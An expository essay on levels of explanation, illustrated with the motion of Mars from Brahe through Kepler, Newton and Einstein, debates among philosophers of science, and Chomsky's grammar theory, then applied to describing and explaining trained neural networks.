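# Levels of explanation from description to theory, and what they say about trained neural networks

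## The four levels, shown on the motion of Mars

Scientific knowledge comes in levels. The lowest is a record of what happened. A law summarizes a pattern in the records, and a theory explains why the law holds. Occasionally someone finds a further theory that explains why the first one works as well as it does and where it stops working. Philosophers of science call these levels of explanation, and most of their stock examples come from physics. The levels also help sort what researchers know about artificial neural networks, the trained programs that underlie today's language models, because it is easy in that field to mistake a well-confirmed law for a theory, or a careful record for either.

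The study of Mars's motion has passed through all four levels, and anyone with a pocket calculator can check most of it.

### Where Mars stands in the sky

On most nights Mars drifts slowly eastward against the stars. About every 26 months it slows, stops, moves westward for about ten weeks, then stops again and resumes its eastward drift. Astronomers call the westward part retrograde motion. In the late sixteenth century the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the planet's position over many years, to within about two arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree. His entries are plain description, giving the planet's angle on each date.

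Yet an observer on the Sun would never see Mars go backwards. Let $\mathbf{m}$ be the arrow from the Sun to Mars and $\mathbf{e}$ the arrow from the Sun to the Earth, and treat both orbits as circles for now. An astronomer on Earth sees Mars along the arrow $\mathbf{m}-\mathbf{e}$. The tip of $\mathbf{m}$ goes round a circle of radius 1.524 (taking the Earth's distance from the Sun as 1) in 1.881 years, and the tip of $-\mathbf{e}$ goes round a circle of radius 1 in one year. The tip of their sum therefore moves round a small circle whose centre moves round a large one. When the Earth overtakes Mars, these two motions are in opposite directions, and Mars appears to move west because the Earth's speed of 30 kilometres a second is greater than Mars's 24.

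Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, used the same construction with the Earth at rest near the middle. The large circle is the deferent and the small one the epicycle. He gave Mars an epicycle of radius 39.5 on a deferent of radius 60, a ratio of 0.658. The radius of the Earth's orbit divided by that of Mars's orbit is 1/1.524, or 0.656. Ptolemy had in effect measured the Earth's orbit to within half a per cent, but he recorded it as a property of Mars. He had to include the Earth's orbit again in the epicycles of Jupiter and Saturn, and his theory does not explain why all three epicycles are synchronized with the Sun. He had to repeat it because of his frame of reference, meaning the standpoint, categories, coordinates or measure in which someone states the facts.

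Phillips and Wilson (2010) call the epicycle an *ad hoc* assumption in *Categorial Compositionality*, a paper on human cognition that uses the planets as an analogy. They mean that it has no connection with the rest of the theory and is motivated only by the need to fit the data. In the Sun-centred system that Nicolaus Copernicus published in 1543, retrograde motion follows from the relative positions of the Earth and the planet. Phillips and Wilson add that better data made it necessary to add epicycles to epicycles in the Earth-centred theory but not in the Sun-centred one. This is too generous to Copernicus, who allowed only uniform circular motion and kept small epicycles in his own system.

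Both frames fit the same nightly observations. The distance between the Earth and Mars on a given date is the same in both, which makes it an invariant, a fact that stays the same under a given change of frame. Whether Mars is moving backwards is not an invariant, because it depends on the frame.

Copernicus's Sun-centred model measured the planets' orbits from the centre of the Earth's orbit, an empty point some distance from the Sun. Johannes Kepler, who inherited Brahe's records, insisted on measuring from the Sun itself because he thought that a spinning Sun drove the planets round. His physics was wrong, but Gingerich (2011), in *Kepler and the laws of nature*, judges that this change of reference point was the major step towards predicting planetary positions ten times more accurately.

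### Kepler's third law

Brahe recorded the direction of Mars but not its distance. Kepler worked out the distances using a method that makes sense only in the Sun's frame. Mars returns to the same place in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is at a different place in its own orbit. Two sightings made 687 days apart therefore give lines of sight to the same point from two different places. The lines cross at Mars, which gives its distance relative to the size of the Earth's orbit.

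With distances and periods for all the known planets in hand, Kepler published in 1619 what is now his third law: the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. If $T$ is the period in years and $a$ the mean distance in units of the Earth's (strictly, half the long axis of the planet's elliptical orbit), then

$$T^2 = a^3.$$

For Mars, $1.524^3 = 3.540$ and $1.881^2 = 3.538$. The small difference comes from rounding the two inputs. The law also holds for planets Kepler didn't know about. Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, is 19.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last about 84 Earth years, which matches the observed value.

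According to Carnap (1966), a scientist arrives at a law of this sort by making repeated measurements, finding regularities and expressing them in a law. His examples are the gas laws and Ohm's law. Such laws are good for predicting, and in one sense they also explain. If someone asks why Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the Sun, we can answer that it is 19.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. But the formula doesn't explain why its exponents are 2 and 3.

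Kepler's law also depends on the frame he calculated in. Ptolemy's geometry gives the ratio of epicycle to deferent for each planet, but no common scale for comparing Mars with Jupiter. He got a scale elsewhere by assuming that the planets' spheres fit snugly inside one another. Once every epicycle is understood as the Earth's orbit, all the planets' distances share a unit, and a law can relate them. Metanexus' *Empirical and Theoretical Laws* makes a similar point about gases, that Boyle's law requires the concept of pressure.

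### Newton's reason for it

Isaac Newton's theory of 1687 contains things that appear in none of Brahe's entries, namely masses and forces. Suppose a planet of mass $m$ goes round the Sun, of mass $M$, in a circle of radius $r$. Gravity pulls it inward with a force $GMm/r^2$, where $G$ is a constant of nature. Keeping any body on a circle at speed $v$ takes an inward force of $mv^2/r$. The planet covers the circumference $2\pi r$ in one period $T$, so $v = 2\pi r/T$, and the force it needs is $4\pi^2 m r/T^2$. Gravity is the only force available, so

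$$\frac{GMm}{r^2} = \frac{4\pi^2 m r}{T^2}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,r^3.$$

The planet's mass has cancelled, so the coefficient of $r^3$ depends only on the Sun and is the same for every planet. Dividing the equation for Mars by the one for the Earth removes this coefficient and leaves Kepler's third law. A longer calculation gives the same result for ellipses, with $a$ in place of $r$.

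In the derivation, the 3 is the sum of two powers of distance from gravity and one from the geometry of the circle. If gravity fell off as the cube of distance, the same algebra would give $T^2$ proportional to $r^4$, and a year on Mars would last 2.32 Earth years. So the period of Mars is evidence about how gravity weakens with distance. Kepler's second law, that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, is not evidence about this. As The Astrophysics Spectator's *The Keplerian Orbit* points out, it follows from the conservation of angular momentum and would hold for any steady pull directed at the Sun.

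Newton's theory also corrects the law it explains. The planet pulls on the Sun as well, so the exact relation, given in the University of Ottawa's *Kepler's Law*, has the sum of the two masses where the derivation above has only $M$. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its year is about one part in two thousand shorter than Kepler's formula implies. For Mars the correction is negligible.

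The same equation works for bodies that don't orbit the Sun. A Macmillan calculus textbook uses it with the Earth's mass and a period of one day to find an orbital radius of about 42,300 kilometres, where communications satellites stay above one spot on the equator. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) also deduces Galileo's law for bodies falling near the ground from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the Earth. Philosophers still dispute whether such a deduction is enough to make a theory explanatory, but it at least connects two laws that had looked unrelated, one about planets and one about dropped stones.

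### Einstein's reason for Newton

Two oddities remained, and the first is that the mass cancels. The $m$ on the left of Newton's equation measures how strongly gravity pulls on the planet, and the $m$ on the right measures how hard the planet is to accelerate. Newton used pendulums to check that the two agree, but his theory doesn't explain why they do.

The other is Mercury, whose perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, creeps forward. Measured from the Earth, the shift is about 5,600 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute). About 5,025 of these appear only because the Earth's axis slowly turns, which moves the zero mark from which astronomers measure. The pull of the other planets, calculated with Newton's theory, accounts for about 532 more, which leaves 43 unexplained.

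Urbain Le Verrier reported such an excess in 1859, so NASA Earth Observatory slightly overstates the case when it writes that Newton's laws stood unchallenged until 1905. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit. The same kind of reasoning had led him to Neptune in 1846, but this time nobody found the planet. In 1894 Asaph Hall instead proposed changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016. He chose that value to give the right figure for Mercury, but within a decade better calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled it out.

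Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in 1915, treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. For a planet going round the Sun it leads to the equation

$$\frac{d^2u}{d\varphi^2} + u = \frac{GM}{h^2} + \frac{3GM}{c^2}\,u^2,$$

where $u$ is 1 divided by the distance from the Sun, $\varphi$ the angle the planet has travelled round it, $h$ the planet's angular momentum per unit of mass and $c$ the speed of light. Strike out the last term and Newton's equation is left, with Kepler's ellipses as its solutions. The last term is smaller than the one before it by a factor of roughly $3v^2/c^2$, which for Mars is about two parts in a hundred million. Newton's theory is accurate for Mars because Mars moves slowly compared with light.

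With the last term kept in, the ellipse no longer quite closes. Its perihelion moves forward on each orbit by an angle of

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)},$$

where $e$ measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle. Mercury gains about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit and completes some 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Mars gains about 1.35 a century. Unlike Hall's exponent, nothing in this formula is free for anyone to adjust, since other measurements had already fixed every quantity in it.

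General relativity also explains why the mass cancels. A freely falling body follows the straightest possible path through curved spacetime, and that path doesn't depend on the body's mass. Where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, Einstein's equations reduce to Newton's, including the inverse-square law, so the theory also explains why the exponent is 2 rather than some nearby value.

### The four levels

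With the case in hand, the definitions are short.

1. A description is a record of what happened or what is there, in chosen categories and units. Brahe's dated angles are one.
2. An empirical law is a general pattern found in descriptions, which predicts new cases without giving a reason why it holds. Kepler's third law is one.
3. A first-order theory is an account of entities, forces or operations from which an empirical law follows, exactly or approximately. For Kepler's law, Newton's gravitation does this.
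4. A second-order theory is an account of why a first-order theory holds, why it and not a rival, and where it fails. General relativity does this for Newton.

A theory's order depends on which law it explains. General relativity is a second-order theory for Kepler's third law and a first-order theory for the advance of Mercury's perihelion, which follows from it directly. The series could continue beyond relativity. According to a physics lecture from the University of New South Wales, relativity is incomplete because nobody has yet reconciled it with quantum theory.

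There is no standard version of these four levels. The lower three belong to a view that many philosophers of science held in the mid-twentieth century, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* calls the received Positivist view. On this view, one explains particular facts by deriving them from empirical laws and initial conditions, and explains the laws by deriving them from a theory. Sellars, an American philosopher who rejected this view, mockingly called it the "layer-cake model". The fourth level comes from explaining the theory itself in the same way. Phillips and Wilson and the UNSW lecture both take this step when they go on from Newton to Einstein, though neither gives it a name or number.

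"First-order" and "second-order" don't have fixed meanings in this use either. Phillips and Wilson, for example, contrast "first-order" with "higher-order" theories of the mind, but define the terms their own way. The use here is also unrelated to first-order logic, in which "all" and "some" range over individual things and not over their properties, and to first-order and higher-order theories of consciousness, which disagree about whether a conscious mental state needs a second state directed at it. "Level" has several meanings too. In Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation*, philosophers use it for levels of description and of reality. The vision scientist David Marr's levels, a scheme for studying anything that processes information, are different again.

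### What a trained network is

An artificial neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the basic kind, which consists of units that each hold a number called an activation. Input units take their activations from outside the network, for instance from the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and pass them to hidden units, often in several layers. The last layer gives the output. Every connection between units has a positive or negative weight. To find its activation, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by its connection's weight, adds the results, and puts the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces anything below a threshold with zero.

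The weights start out random, so the network's output is useless until training changes them. Training requires examples of inputs with the desired outputs, and a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The usual way to reduce the loss is gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

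The simplest case is a network with one weight $w$, whose output is $w$ times its input. If $w$ starts at 0.5, the input is 2 and the desired output is 3, the network outputs 1. With the squared error as its loss, the loss is $(1-3)^2 = 4$. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is $2 \times (1-3) \times 2 = -8$, so raising $w$ lowers the loss. Moving $w$ against the slope by 0.05 times the slope's size brings $w$ to 0.9, the output to 1.8 and the loss to 1.44. The next step lowers the loss to about 0.52, and further steps keep lowering it. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way, using an algorithm called backpropagation to find all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers. In a language model, the desired output is the word, or piece of a word, that came next in some text, and the loss is small when the network gave that word a high probability.

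A network's weights are fixed after training, while its activations change with each input. Anyone who has the file of weights can print out every weight, and every activation on any input. Kepler had no such complete record of the Solar System. But a complete printout is still a description, and a person could read it for years without learning why the network does what it does.

People make three kinds of claims about trained networks, and one small, old example can illustrate all of them. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into their past tenses. They started with a set containing many irregular verbs, then moved on to 460 verbs, most of them regular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the network learned the 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training. Along the way it went through a stage of producing forms such as "broked",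 as children do, and further training removed these errors.

That is a descriptive account, which states a network's behaviour or internal statistics without claiming what produces them. A functional account states what a network or part of it computes, or what role a state plays, regardless of what carries it out. An example is the claim that at the "broked" stage the network applies a general rule, "add -ed", to verbs that are exceptions to it. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince disputed such claims in 1988, pointing out that the network did poorly on some regular verbs it had not been trained on, which is hard to reconcile with its having mastered the rule. A mechanistic account states which parts of a network do what, and how together they produce a behaviour. For "broked", it would have to identify the connections that switch on the "-ed" ending and show how they come to outweigh the ones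 that would have produced "broke".

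## How a theory explains a law

Newton's derivation of Kepler's third law takes a few lines of algebra. Nearly everyone agrees that it explains the law, but philosophers have argued since the 1940s about why it does. On one view, the deduction is enough, because explaining something means deriving it from something more general. Other views emphasize causes, mechanisms, or how Newton's theory corrects Kepler's law. Deductions are easier to find than explanations, so the choice between these views matters in any field with many laws and few theories.

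### Explanation as deduction

The first view got its standard form in 1948, when Hempel and Oppenheim set out a pattern that they thought every scientific explanation follows. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms before the mercury does, so it expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass. This account combines facts about one thermometer with general laws about heat and expansion, and the drop and the rise both follow from them. In schematic form:

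$$
\begin{array}{ll}
C_1, C_2, \dots, C_k & \text{particular conditions}\\
L_1, L_2, \dots, L_r & \text{general laws}\\
\hline
E & \text{what is to be explained}
\end{array}
$$

Hempel and Oppenheim called everything above the line the explanans and the sentence below it the explanandum. They imposed four conditions:

1. $E$ must follow logically from the premises.
2. The premises must include general laws, and the deduction must need them.
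3. It must be possible, at least in principle, to test the premises by observation or experiment.
4. The premises must be true.

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" comes from the Greek word for law). In this model, a prediction is the same argument as an explanation, but made before the event instead of after it.

The sentence $E$ can also be a law. Kepler's third law, for example, is deduced from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation and the fact that the Sun is far heavier than any planet. A chain of such deductions gives the levels of explanation.

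But Hempel and Oppenheim conceded in a footnote that they didn't know what makes one law higher than another. Kepler's laws follow from a statement that joins them to Boyle's law about gases with the word "and". This combined statement is stronger than either of its parts, but the deduction explains nothing because it just repeats Kepler's laws. Hempel and Oppenheim left open how to tell levels of explanation apart, and restricted their formal definition to the explanation of particular events.

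In 1974 the philosopher Michael Friedman proposed that a real explanation reduces the number of independent laws we have to accept. Joining Kepler's laws to Boyle's law still leaves two unrelated subjects, whereas Newton's theory covers the planets, falling stones and the tides with one set of principles. Einstein had praised Newton in similar terms. Rivadulla (2016), in *Scientific Explanation from an Antirealist Point View*, quotes a 1927 article in which Einstein complained that Kepler's three laws were logically independent and showed no inner connection. Friedman's proposal needs a way of counting laws, which is difficult because a law about all planets can always be split into a law about Mars and a law about the rest. Philip Kitcher showed in 1976 that Friedman's method of counting didn't work.

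### Flagpoles and their shadows

When the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a shadow 17.3 metres long. The pole's height, the Sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines imply the shadow's length and explain it. But we can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the Sun's angle and the same law. This second deduction meets all four conditions, yet the shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height. Sylvain Bromberger raised this problem in the 1960s, using the Empire State Building instead of a flagpole.

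van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, replied with a ghost story. A guest at a country house learns from a maid, who then disappears through the wall, why the tower outside is so tall. The owner had murdered a woman he loved, and he vowed that at every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared himself to her. So here, it seems, the shadow explains the height. Van Fraassen used the story in support of his view that what counts as an explanation depends on the context in which someone asks for one. I don't think anyone who believes in causes needs to be troubled by it, though.

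The owner's wish for a shadow determined the tower's height, and that wish came before the tower. The actual shadow came afterwards and still does not explain the height.

The flagpole problem also arises in astronomy. Astronomers rearrange Newton's formula to calculate the Sun's mass from the length of the Earth's year and the size of its orbit, but the length of the year is not why the Sun has that mass.

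Deductions between laws can also run both ways. The acceleration that keeps a planet on a circle is $4\pi^2 r/T^2$. Substituting Kepler's $T^2 = kr^3$ gives $4\pi^2/(kr^2)$, a pull that weakens with the square of the distance. Newton argued in this direction too, when he used Kepler's law as evidence for gravity. The deduction alone therefore doesn't settle which law explains the other. With the flagpole, we can settle it by experiment. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole. We can't change the exponent in the law of gravity to see what happens to Kepler's law, so the case that gravity explains Kepler's law has to rest on other grounds, such as the number of other things gravity accounts for.

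### Laws as things to be explained

In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, Robert Cummins doubts that deducing something from laws explains it, at least in psychology. He compares such deductions to Molière's joke about doctors who explain that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. He argues that a law restates what happens in more general terms, so the law itself needs explaining.

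He points out that psychologists usually call their best-confirmed laws "effects". In the McGurk effect, a film of a mouth forming one syllable changes which syllable viewers hear on the soundtrack. Citing the McGurk effect doesn't explain why this happens, because the term only names what happens.

Physics has such laws too. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of the visible light that hydrogen gives off:

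$$\lambda = 3645.6\,\frac{n^2}{n^2-4}.$$

The unit is the ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre. Setting $n$ to 3 gives 6,562, which is red light, and setting it to 4 gives 4,861, which is blue-green. Finding light at these wavelengths confirms the formula, but, as Cummins notes, nobody thinks that the formula explains why the light is there. Niels Bohr supplied a reason in 1913. He proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, in proportion to $-1/n^2$, and that the atom gives off light when the electron drops from one to another. For drops to the second energy this gives

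$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = R\left(\frac{1}{4}-\frac{1}{n^2}\right),$$

which is Balmer's formula with $R = 4/3645.6$. Bohr could also calculate $R$ from the charge and mass of the electron and other constants that physicists had already measured.

Cummins's own example from physics is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained it by proposing that light comes in packets, and he derived an equation from this idea. Robert Millikan spent years testing the equation, and in 1916 he reported that it was right but that he didn't believe in the packets. Einstein's Nobel Prize citation credits him with discovering the law of the photoelectric effect, although Cummins writes that he won the prize for explaining it. This makes the effect a better example than Cummins intended, because it shows that scientists can accept a law without accepting the theory that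 explains it.

Cummins also separates explaining from predicting, which Hempel and Oppenheim had treated as two uses of the same argument. We understand why a falling leaf swirls but can't predict its path, and sailors predicted tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them. Cummins adds that Newton's explanation didn't improve the predictions at all, which may have been true at first. Since the nineteenth century, however, makers of tide tables have worked out the tide's rhythms from the motions of the Moon and Sun, and used local records to measure each rhythm's strength in a given harbour.

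According to Cummins, saying that a hypothesis "explains the data" adds to the confusion, because it usually means only that the data support the hypothesis. In 1988, James Bogen and James Woodward drew a related distinction between data and phenomena. Their best-known example is the melting point of lead, about 327 degrees Celsius. Repeated measurements give slightly different readings, which are the data. From these the experimenter infers the melting point, which is the phenomenon. A theory of metals can explain why lead melts at 327 degrees, but not why the fourth reading was 326.8, which may have been due to a draught or a badly made thermometer.

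Moving from a description to a law requires judging how much of the record is noise. One of Kepler's models of Mars's orbit disagreed with Brahe's positions by up to eight arcminutes. He rejected the model because he trusted Brahe's observations to be more accurate than that, and he eventually arrived at the ellipse. If he had attributed the discrepancy to observational error, he could have kept the circle. James McAllister objected to Bogen and Woodward in 1997 that one can split any data set into pattern and noise in many ways, so the phenomena depend partly on how much noise an investigator will accept. The objection has some force for a single set of records, but less when different instruments and methods keep giving the same melting point.

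Cummins explains a psychological ability by breaking it down into simpler abilities rather than by citing a law. The physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge proposed a more general approach, which is to look for the mechanism. He distinguished subsuming a case under a law, which shows that the case fits a pattern, from explaining it, which shows the process that produces the pattern. Morphine, the main drug in opium, attaches to receptors on nerve cells and makes the cells less likely to fire. In Bunge's sense, this begins to explain why opium causes sleep, whereas saying that opium has a "dormitive virtue" doesn't, because it describes no process. One could still write the explanation as a deduction, but for Bunge the premises must describe the mechanism.

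Newton's account of gravity is a hard case for this view. He gave a formula for the force but declined to guess at its cause, and Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz both objected that a pull across empty space was not a mechanism. Whether Newton explained Kepler's law depends on whether a force counts as part of a mechanism. If a mechanism must consist of parts that push on one another, neither he nor anyone else explained the law for two centuries. It seems better to let forces count, so the definition of a first-order theory allows for them.

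Cummins makes an exception for fundamental physics, where we can only state how things are. His complaint is about laws "in situ", which hold only for a particular kind of system, such as a liver or an engine, because of how it is put together. But Kepler's third law is one of these. It holds for the planets because the Solar System has one very heavy body in the middle and much lighter ones far apart around it. Newton's explanation uses both this arrangement, as Cummins would want, and general laws, as Hempel would want. Any regularity in a trained neural network's behaviour is also a law in situ, since it depends on how the network is built and what it was trained on.

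### How Newton corrected Kepler

In the layer-cake model, observation supplies finished laws, which theories then explain. Hempel himself noticed that if theories only connect laws about observable things, one could in principle keep the laws and discard the theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sellars later rejected the model because he thought observation did not supply finished laws. He wrote that a theory explains why things obey the laws that they do "to the extent that they do".

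In a 1961 essay, he imagined samples of gold that look the same on every ordinary test but dissolve in acid at different rates. Someone who relies on observation alone finds a puzzling spread of results and no law. A chemist who supposes that gold comes in two microscopic structures can explain each rate and why the search for one law for all gold failed.

Kepler's third law gives us a real case with numbers. The simple derivation holds the Sun still, whereas in fact both bodies move round their common centre of mass. If they are a distance $r$ apart, the planet's circle has a radius of only $rM/(M+m)$. Setting the pull of gravity equal to the force that this smaller circle requires gives

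$$\frac{GMm}{r^2} = \frac{4\pi^2 m}{T^2}\cdot\frac{rM}{M+m}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 r^3}{G(M+m)}.$$

For an ellipse, $a$ replaces $r$ as before. The planet's mass no longer cancels, so the coefficient is slightly different for every planet. The correction is about 0.05 per cent for Jupiter, or two days in almost twelve years, and about ten seconds for Mars. For two stars of equal mass, the original law gives a period 41 per cent too long because it leaves out the second mass.

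Newton's theory explains why the planets obey Kepler's third law and how closely they obey it, as Sellars said a theory should. He was also right that observation alone would not have led to the corrected law. Carnap holds that theoretical laws differ from empirical ones in the kind of terms they contain, not in how certain they are. Kepler's law contains only periods and distances, while the corrected law also contains the mass of Jupiter, which we cannot weigh directly.

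Sellars's further claim, that generalizations from observation alone are not laws of nature, is harder to accept. Kepler found his law without using masses or forces, and it correctly gives the periods of planets that nobody had seen in his lifetime. The law is slightly wrong, but if that disqualifies it as a law, it also disqualifies Newton's law of gravitation.

Bohr's theory made the same kind of correction to Balmer's formula. In 1913 the astronomer Alfred Fowler objected that some light from electrically charged helium didn't fit the theory. Bohr had predicted that helium's value of $R$ would be exactly four times hydrogen's, but Fowler measured a ratio of 4.0016. Bohr replied that he had held the nucleus still to simplify the calculation. When he let it move, as the Sun does in Newton's theory, he got 4.00163.

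### Does Newton contradict Kepler?

Newton's theory implies that the planets don't quite follow Kepler's laws, so the two can't both be exactly true. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem used this point to argue that Newton couldn't have arrived at his theory of gravity by generalizing from Kepler's laws, because a generalization can't contradict the laws it came from. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, accepts Duhem's point and extends it to Galileo's law that a falling body accelerates at a constant rate. Newton's theory implies that the acceleration increases as the body gets closer to the Earth's centre, by about three parts in 100,000 over a fall of 100 metres.

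Newton's explanation of Kepler's law fails two of the conditions Hempel and Oppenheim set in 1948. It fails the first because the exact form of the law doesn't follow from Newton's theory, and the fourth because general relativity has shown that the theory isn't exactly true. Hempel and Oppenheim had accepted as a general rule that an explanation with false premises was never correct, whatever the evidence at the time. Applied strictly, this rule would mean that Newton never explained the motion of the planets, and that Einstein may not have either.

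Paul Feyerabend rejected the whole deductive picture. In an essay published in the same volume as Hempel's 1962 essay, he used Galileo's law to argue that new theories typically contradict the old ones they are supposed to explain. He also argued that words change their meaning from one theory to the next. Mass is a fixed property of a body for Newton, but in relativity it is related to energy and, on some definitions, depends on the observer's motion. A sentence about mass deduced from Einstein's theory may therefore mean something different from Newton's, even if the wording is the same.

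The usual reply to the first argument is that an approximate derivation is enough. Hempel wrote in a footnote that a theory normally shows that a law holds only within a certain range, and only approximately even there. Such a derivation can still be rigorous, because it can prove exactly how far the law may be off. For example, Newton's theory strictly implies that a lone planet with less than a thousandth of the Sun's mass has a period within 0.05 per cent of Kepler's value. Robertson and Wilson mention Kenneth Schaffner's refinement of the older account of how one theory reduces to another. In Schaffner's version, one deduces a corrected form of the old theory, which must closely resemble the original.

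An approximate derivation needs to state the size of its error as a number. Almost any smooth curve approximates almost any other over a short enough stretch, so without that number the derivation would explain as little as deriving Kepler's laws from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law.

Feyerabend's argument about meaning barely weakens Newton's explanation of Kepler's laws, because Kepler and Newton meant the same thing by a year and nearly the same thing by a distance. The argument is a more serious problem for general relativity's explanation of Newton's theory. General relativity implies that planets move almost as they would if Newton's gravitational force existed, but it contains no such force, so it can't show that the force is approximately real.

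Rivadulla draws a stronger conclusion from this. Newton's theory and Einstein's are incompatible, and Kepler's third law follows from both, so in his view neither derivation can give us the cause of the planets' motion. For a light planet on a circular orbit, general relativity gives exactly $T^2 = 4\pi^2r^3/(GM)$, provided that $r$ means the orbit's circumference divided by $2\pi$ and that a distant clock measures $T$. The same formula follows from a force in Newton's theory and from curved spacetime in Einstein's, so a successful derivation of Kepler's law can't establish what moves the planets. Something may still move them, and we may be able to find out what it is from other evidence, such as the full advance of Mercury's perihelion, which follows only from general relativity.

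### A grammar and a theory of grammars

Second-order theories also exist outside physics. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished several levels at which an account of language can succeed. A collection of sentences that English speakers accept or reject is a description. One pattern in it is that English forms yes-or-no questions by moving a word to the front of a statement, so "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?" A grammar is a system of rules and categories from which such patterns follow, so it is a first-order theory of one language. Chomsky called a grammar "descriptively adequate" if it correctly captures what a speaker knows, although in the terms used here it is already a theory.

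Chomsky cared most about why speakers have this grammar and not another that fits what they heard as children. Two rules can turn "The man is tall" into "Is the man tall?" One moves the first "is" in the sentence, and the other moves the "is" of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The man who is tall is in the room." The first produces "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which no English speaker would accept. Chomsky claimed that children hardly ever hear the sentences that would rule out the first rule, yet never try it. He proposed that people are born with limits on which grammars they can learn, and that these limits exclude rules that count words without regard to phrases. He called a theory of language "explanatorily adequate" if it could pick out the right grammar from what a child hears.

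Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested part of this in 1987 by having 30 children aged three to five put questions of this kind to a Jabba the Hutt doll. The children made many mistakes, but none that the first rule would produce. This supports the claim about what children do, but not necessarily the claim that they are born disposed to do it. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued in 2002 that the decisive sentences are more common than Chomsky supposed, in which case children might learn the right rule from what they hear. The two sides largely agree on the grammar but disagree about the second-order theory.

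Chomsky's theory does only part of what general relativity does. It is meant to explain why one grammar is selected over its rivals, but it doesn't correct the grammar or predict how large its errors will be. English speakers do depart from their grammar. Most can't follow "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", even though it is grammatical. The usual explanation, that they run out of short-term memory, comes from psychology, not from the theory of possible grammars.

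### Whether the levels end

In *Beyond Explanatory Adequacy*, an essay from the early 2000s, Chomsky went a step further and asked why the inborn limits are what they are. The definition of the levels allows a third-order theory, or a fourth. On Hempel's model, explaining a law requires a more comprehensive one, so if there is a most comprehensive law, it has no explanation. Cummins reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. We explain an engine's behaviour by its construction, but the laws of motion apply to all things, and all things share no special construction that could explain why they obey those laws.

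Physics may end in a law like this, or it may never end. Either way, the explanations we have would still be explanations, because a theory can explain a law before anyone has explained the theory's own premises. Otherwise, nobody could ever have explained anything. Newton explained Kepler's third law without knowing why gravity exists, and Einstein's later work made that explanation more precise but no more of an explanation.

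A higher-level theory isn't always more useful. Robertson and Wilson describe a child who gets an answer to a "why" question, frowns, and asks the same question again. She understood the answer, but it was the wrong kind. Going up a level to general relativity helps someone who wants to know why Newton's theory works, but not someone who wants to know why a year on Mars lasts 687 days, because it makes the calculation harder and changes the result too little to notice.

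Robertson and Wilson report that philosophers widely agree that the best explanation need not be the most fundamental one. (They call the less fundamental levels "higher", the reverse of the order used here.) A less fundamental explanation can leave out details that make no difference to the result, and it is often the only one anyone can calculate. Some philosophers would stop talking about levels altogether. Markus Eronen, for example, thinks the concepts of size and of what things are made of would serve better. His objection doesn't carry over easily to the four levels, because their order depends on which statement explains which, not on size.

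Satellite engineers use two of the levels at once. Newton's theory is nearly good enough for calculating a GPS satellite's orbit, but not for setting its clock, which relativity predicts will gain about 38 microseconds a day relative to clocks on the ground. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds, so the engineers set the clocks to run slightly slow before launch.

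## Descriptions and empirical laws of trained networks

The most familiar description of a language model is a benchmark score. In *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Large Language Model Training* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind report that their model Chinchilla averaged 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The score records how one network did on one set of questions, much as one of Brahe's observations records where Mars was on one night. It doesn't explain why Chinchilla got the other questions wrong.

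A researcher who wants more detail can list the wrong answers, or the probability the network gave to each option. The most detailed description of all is a trace, which lists every step of the network's arithmetic on one input. Take a toy network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units. The first hidden unit adds the inputs. The second adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is the first unit's activation minus twice the second's. If both inputs are 1, the trace is

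$$1+1=2,\qquad 1+1-1=1,\qquad 2-2\times 1=0.$$

This proves that the output is 0, but it doesn't show that the output would have been 1 if either input had been 0, or that the network detects whether its inputs differ.

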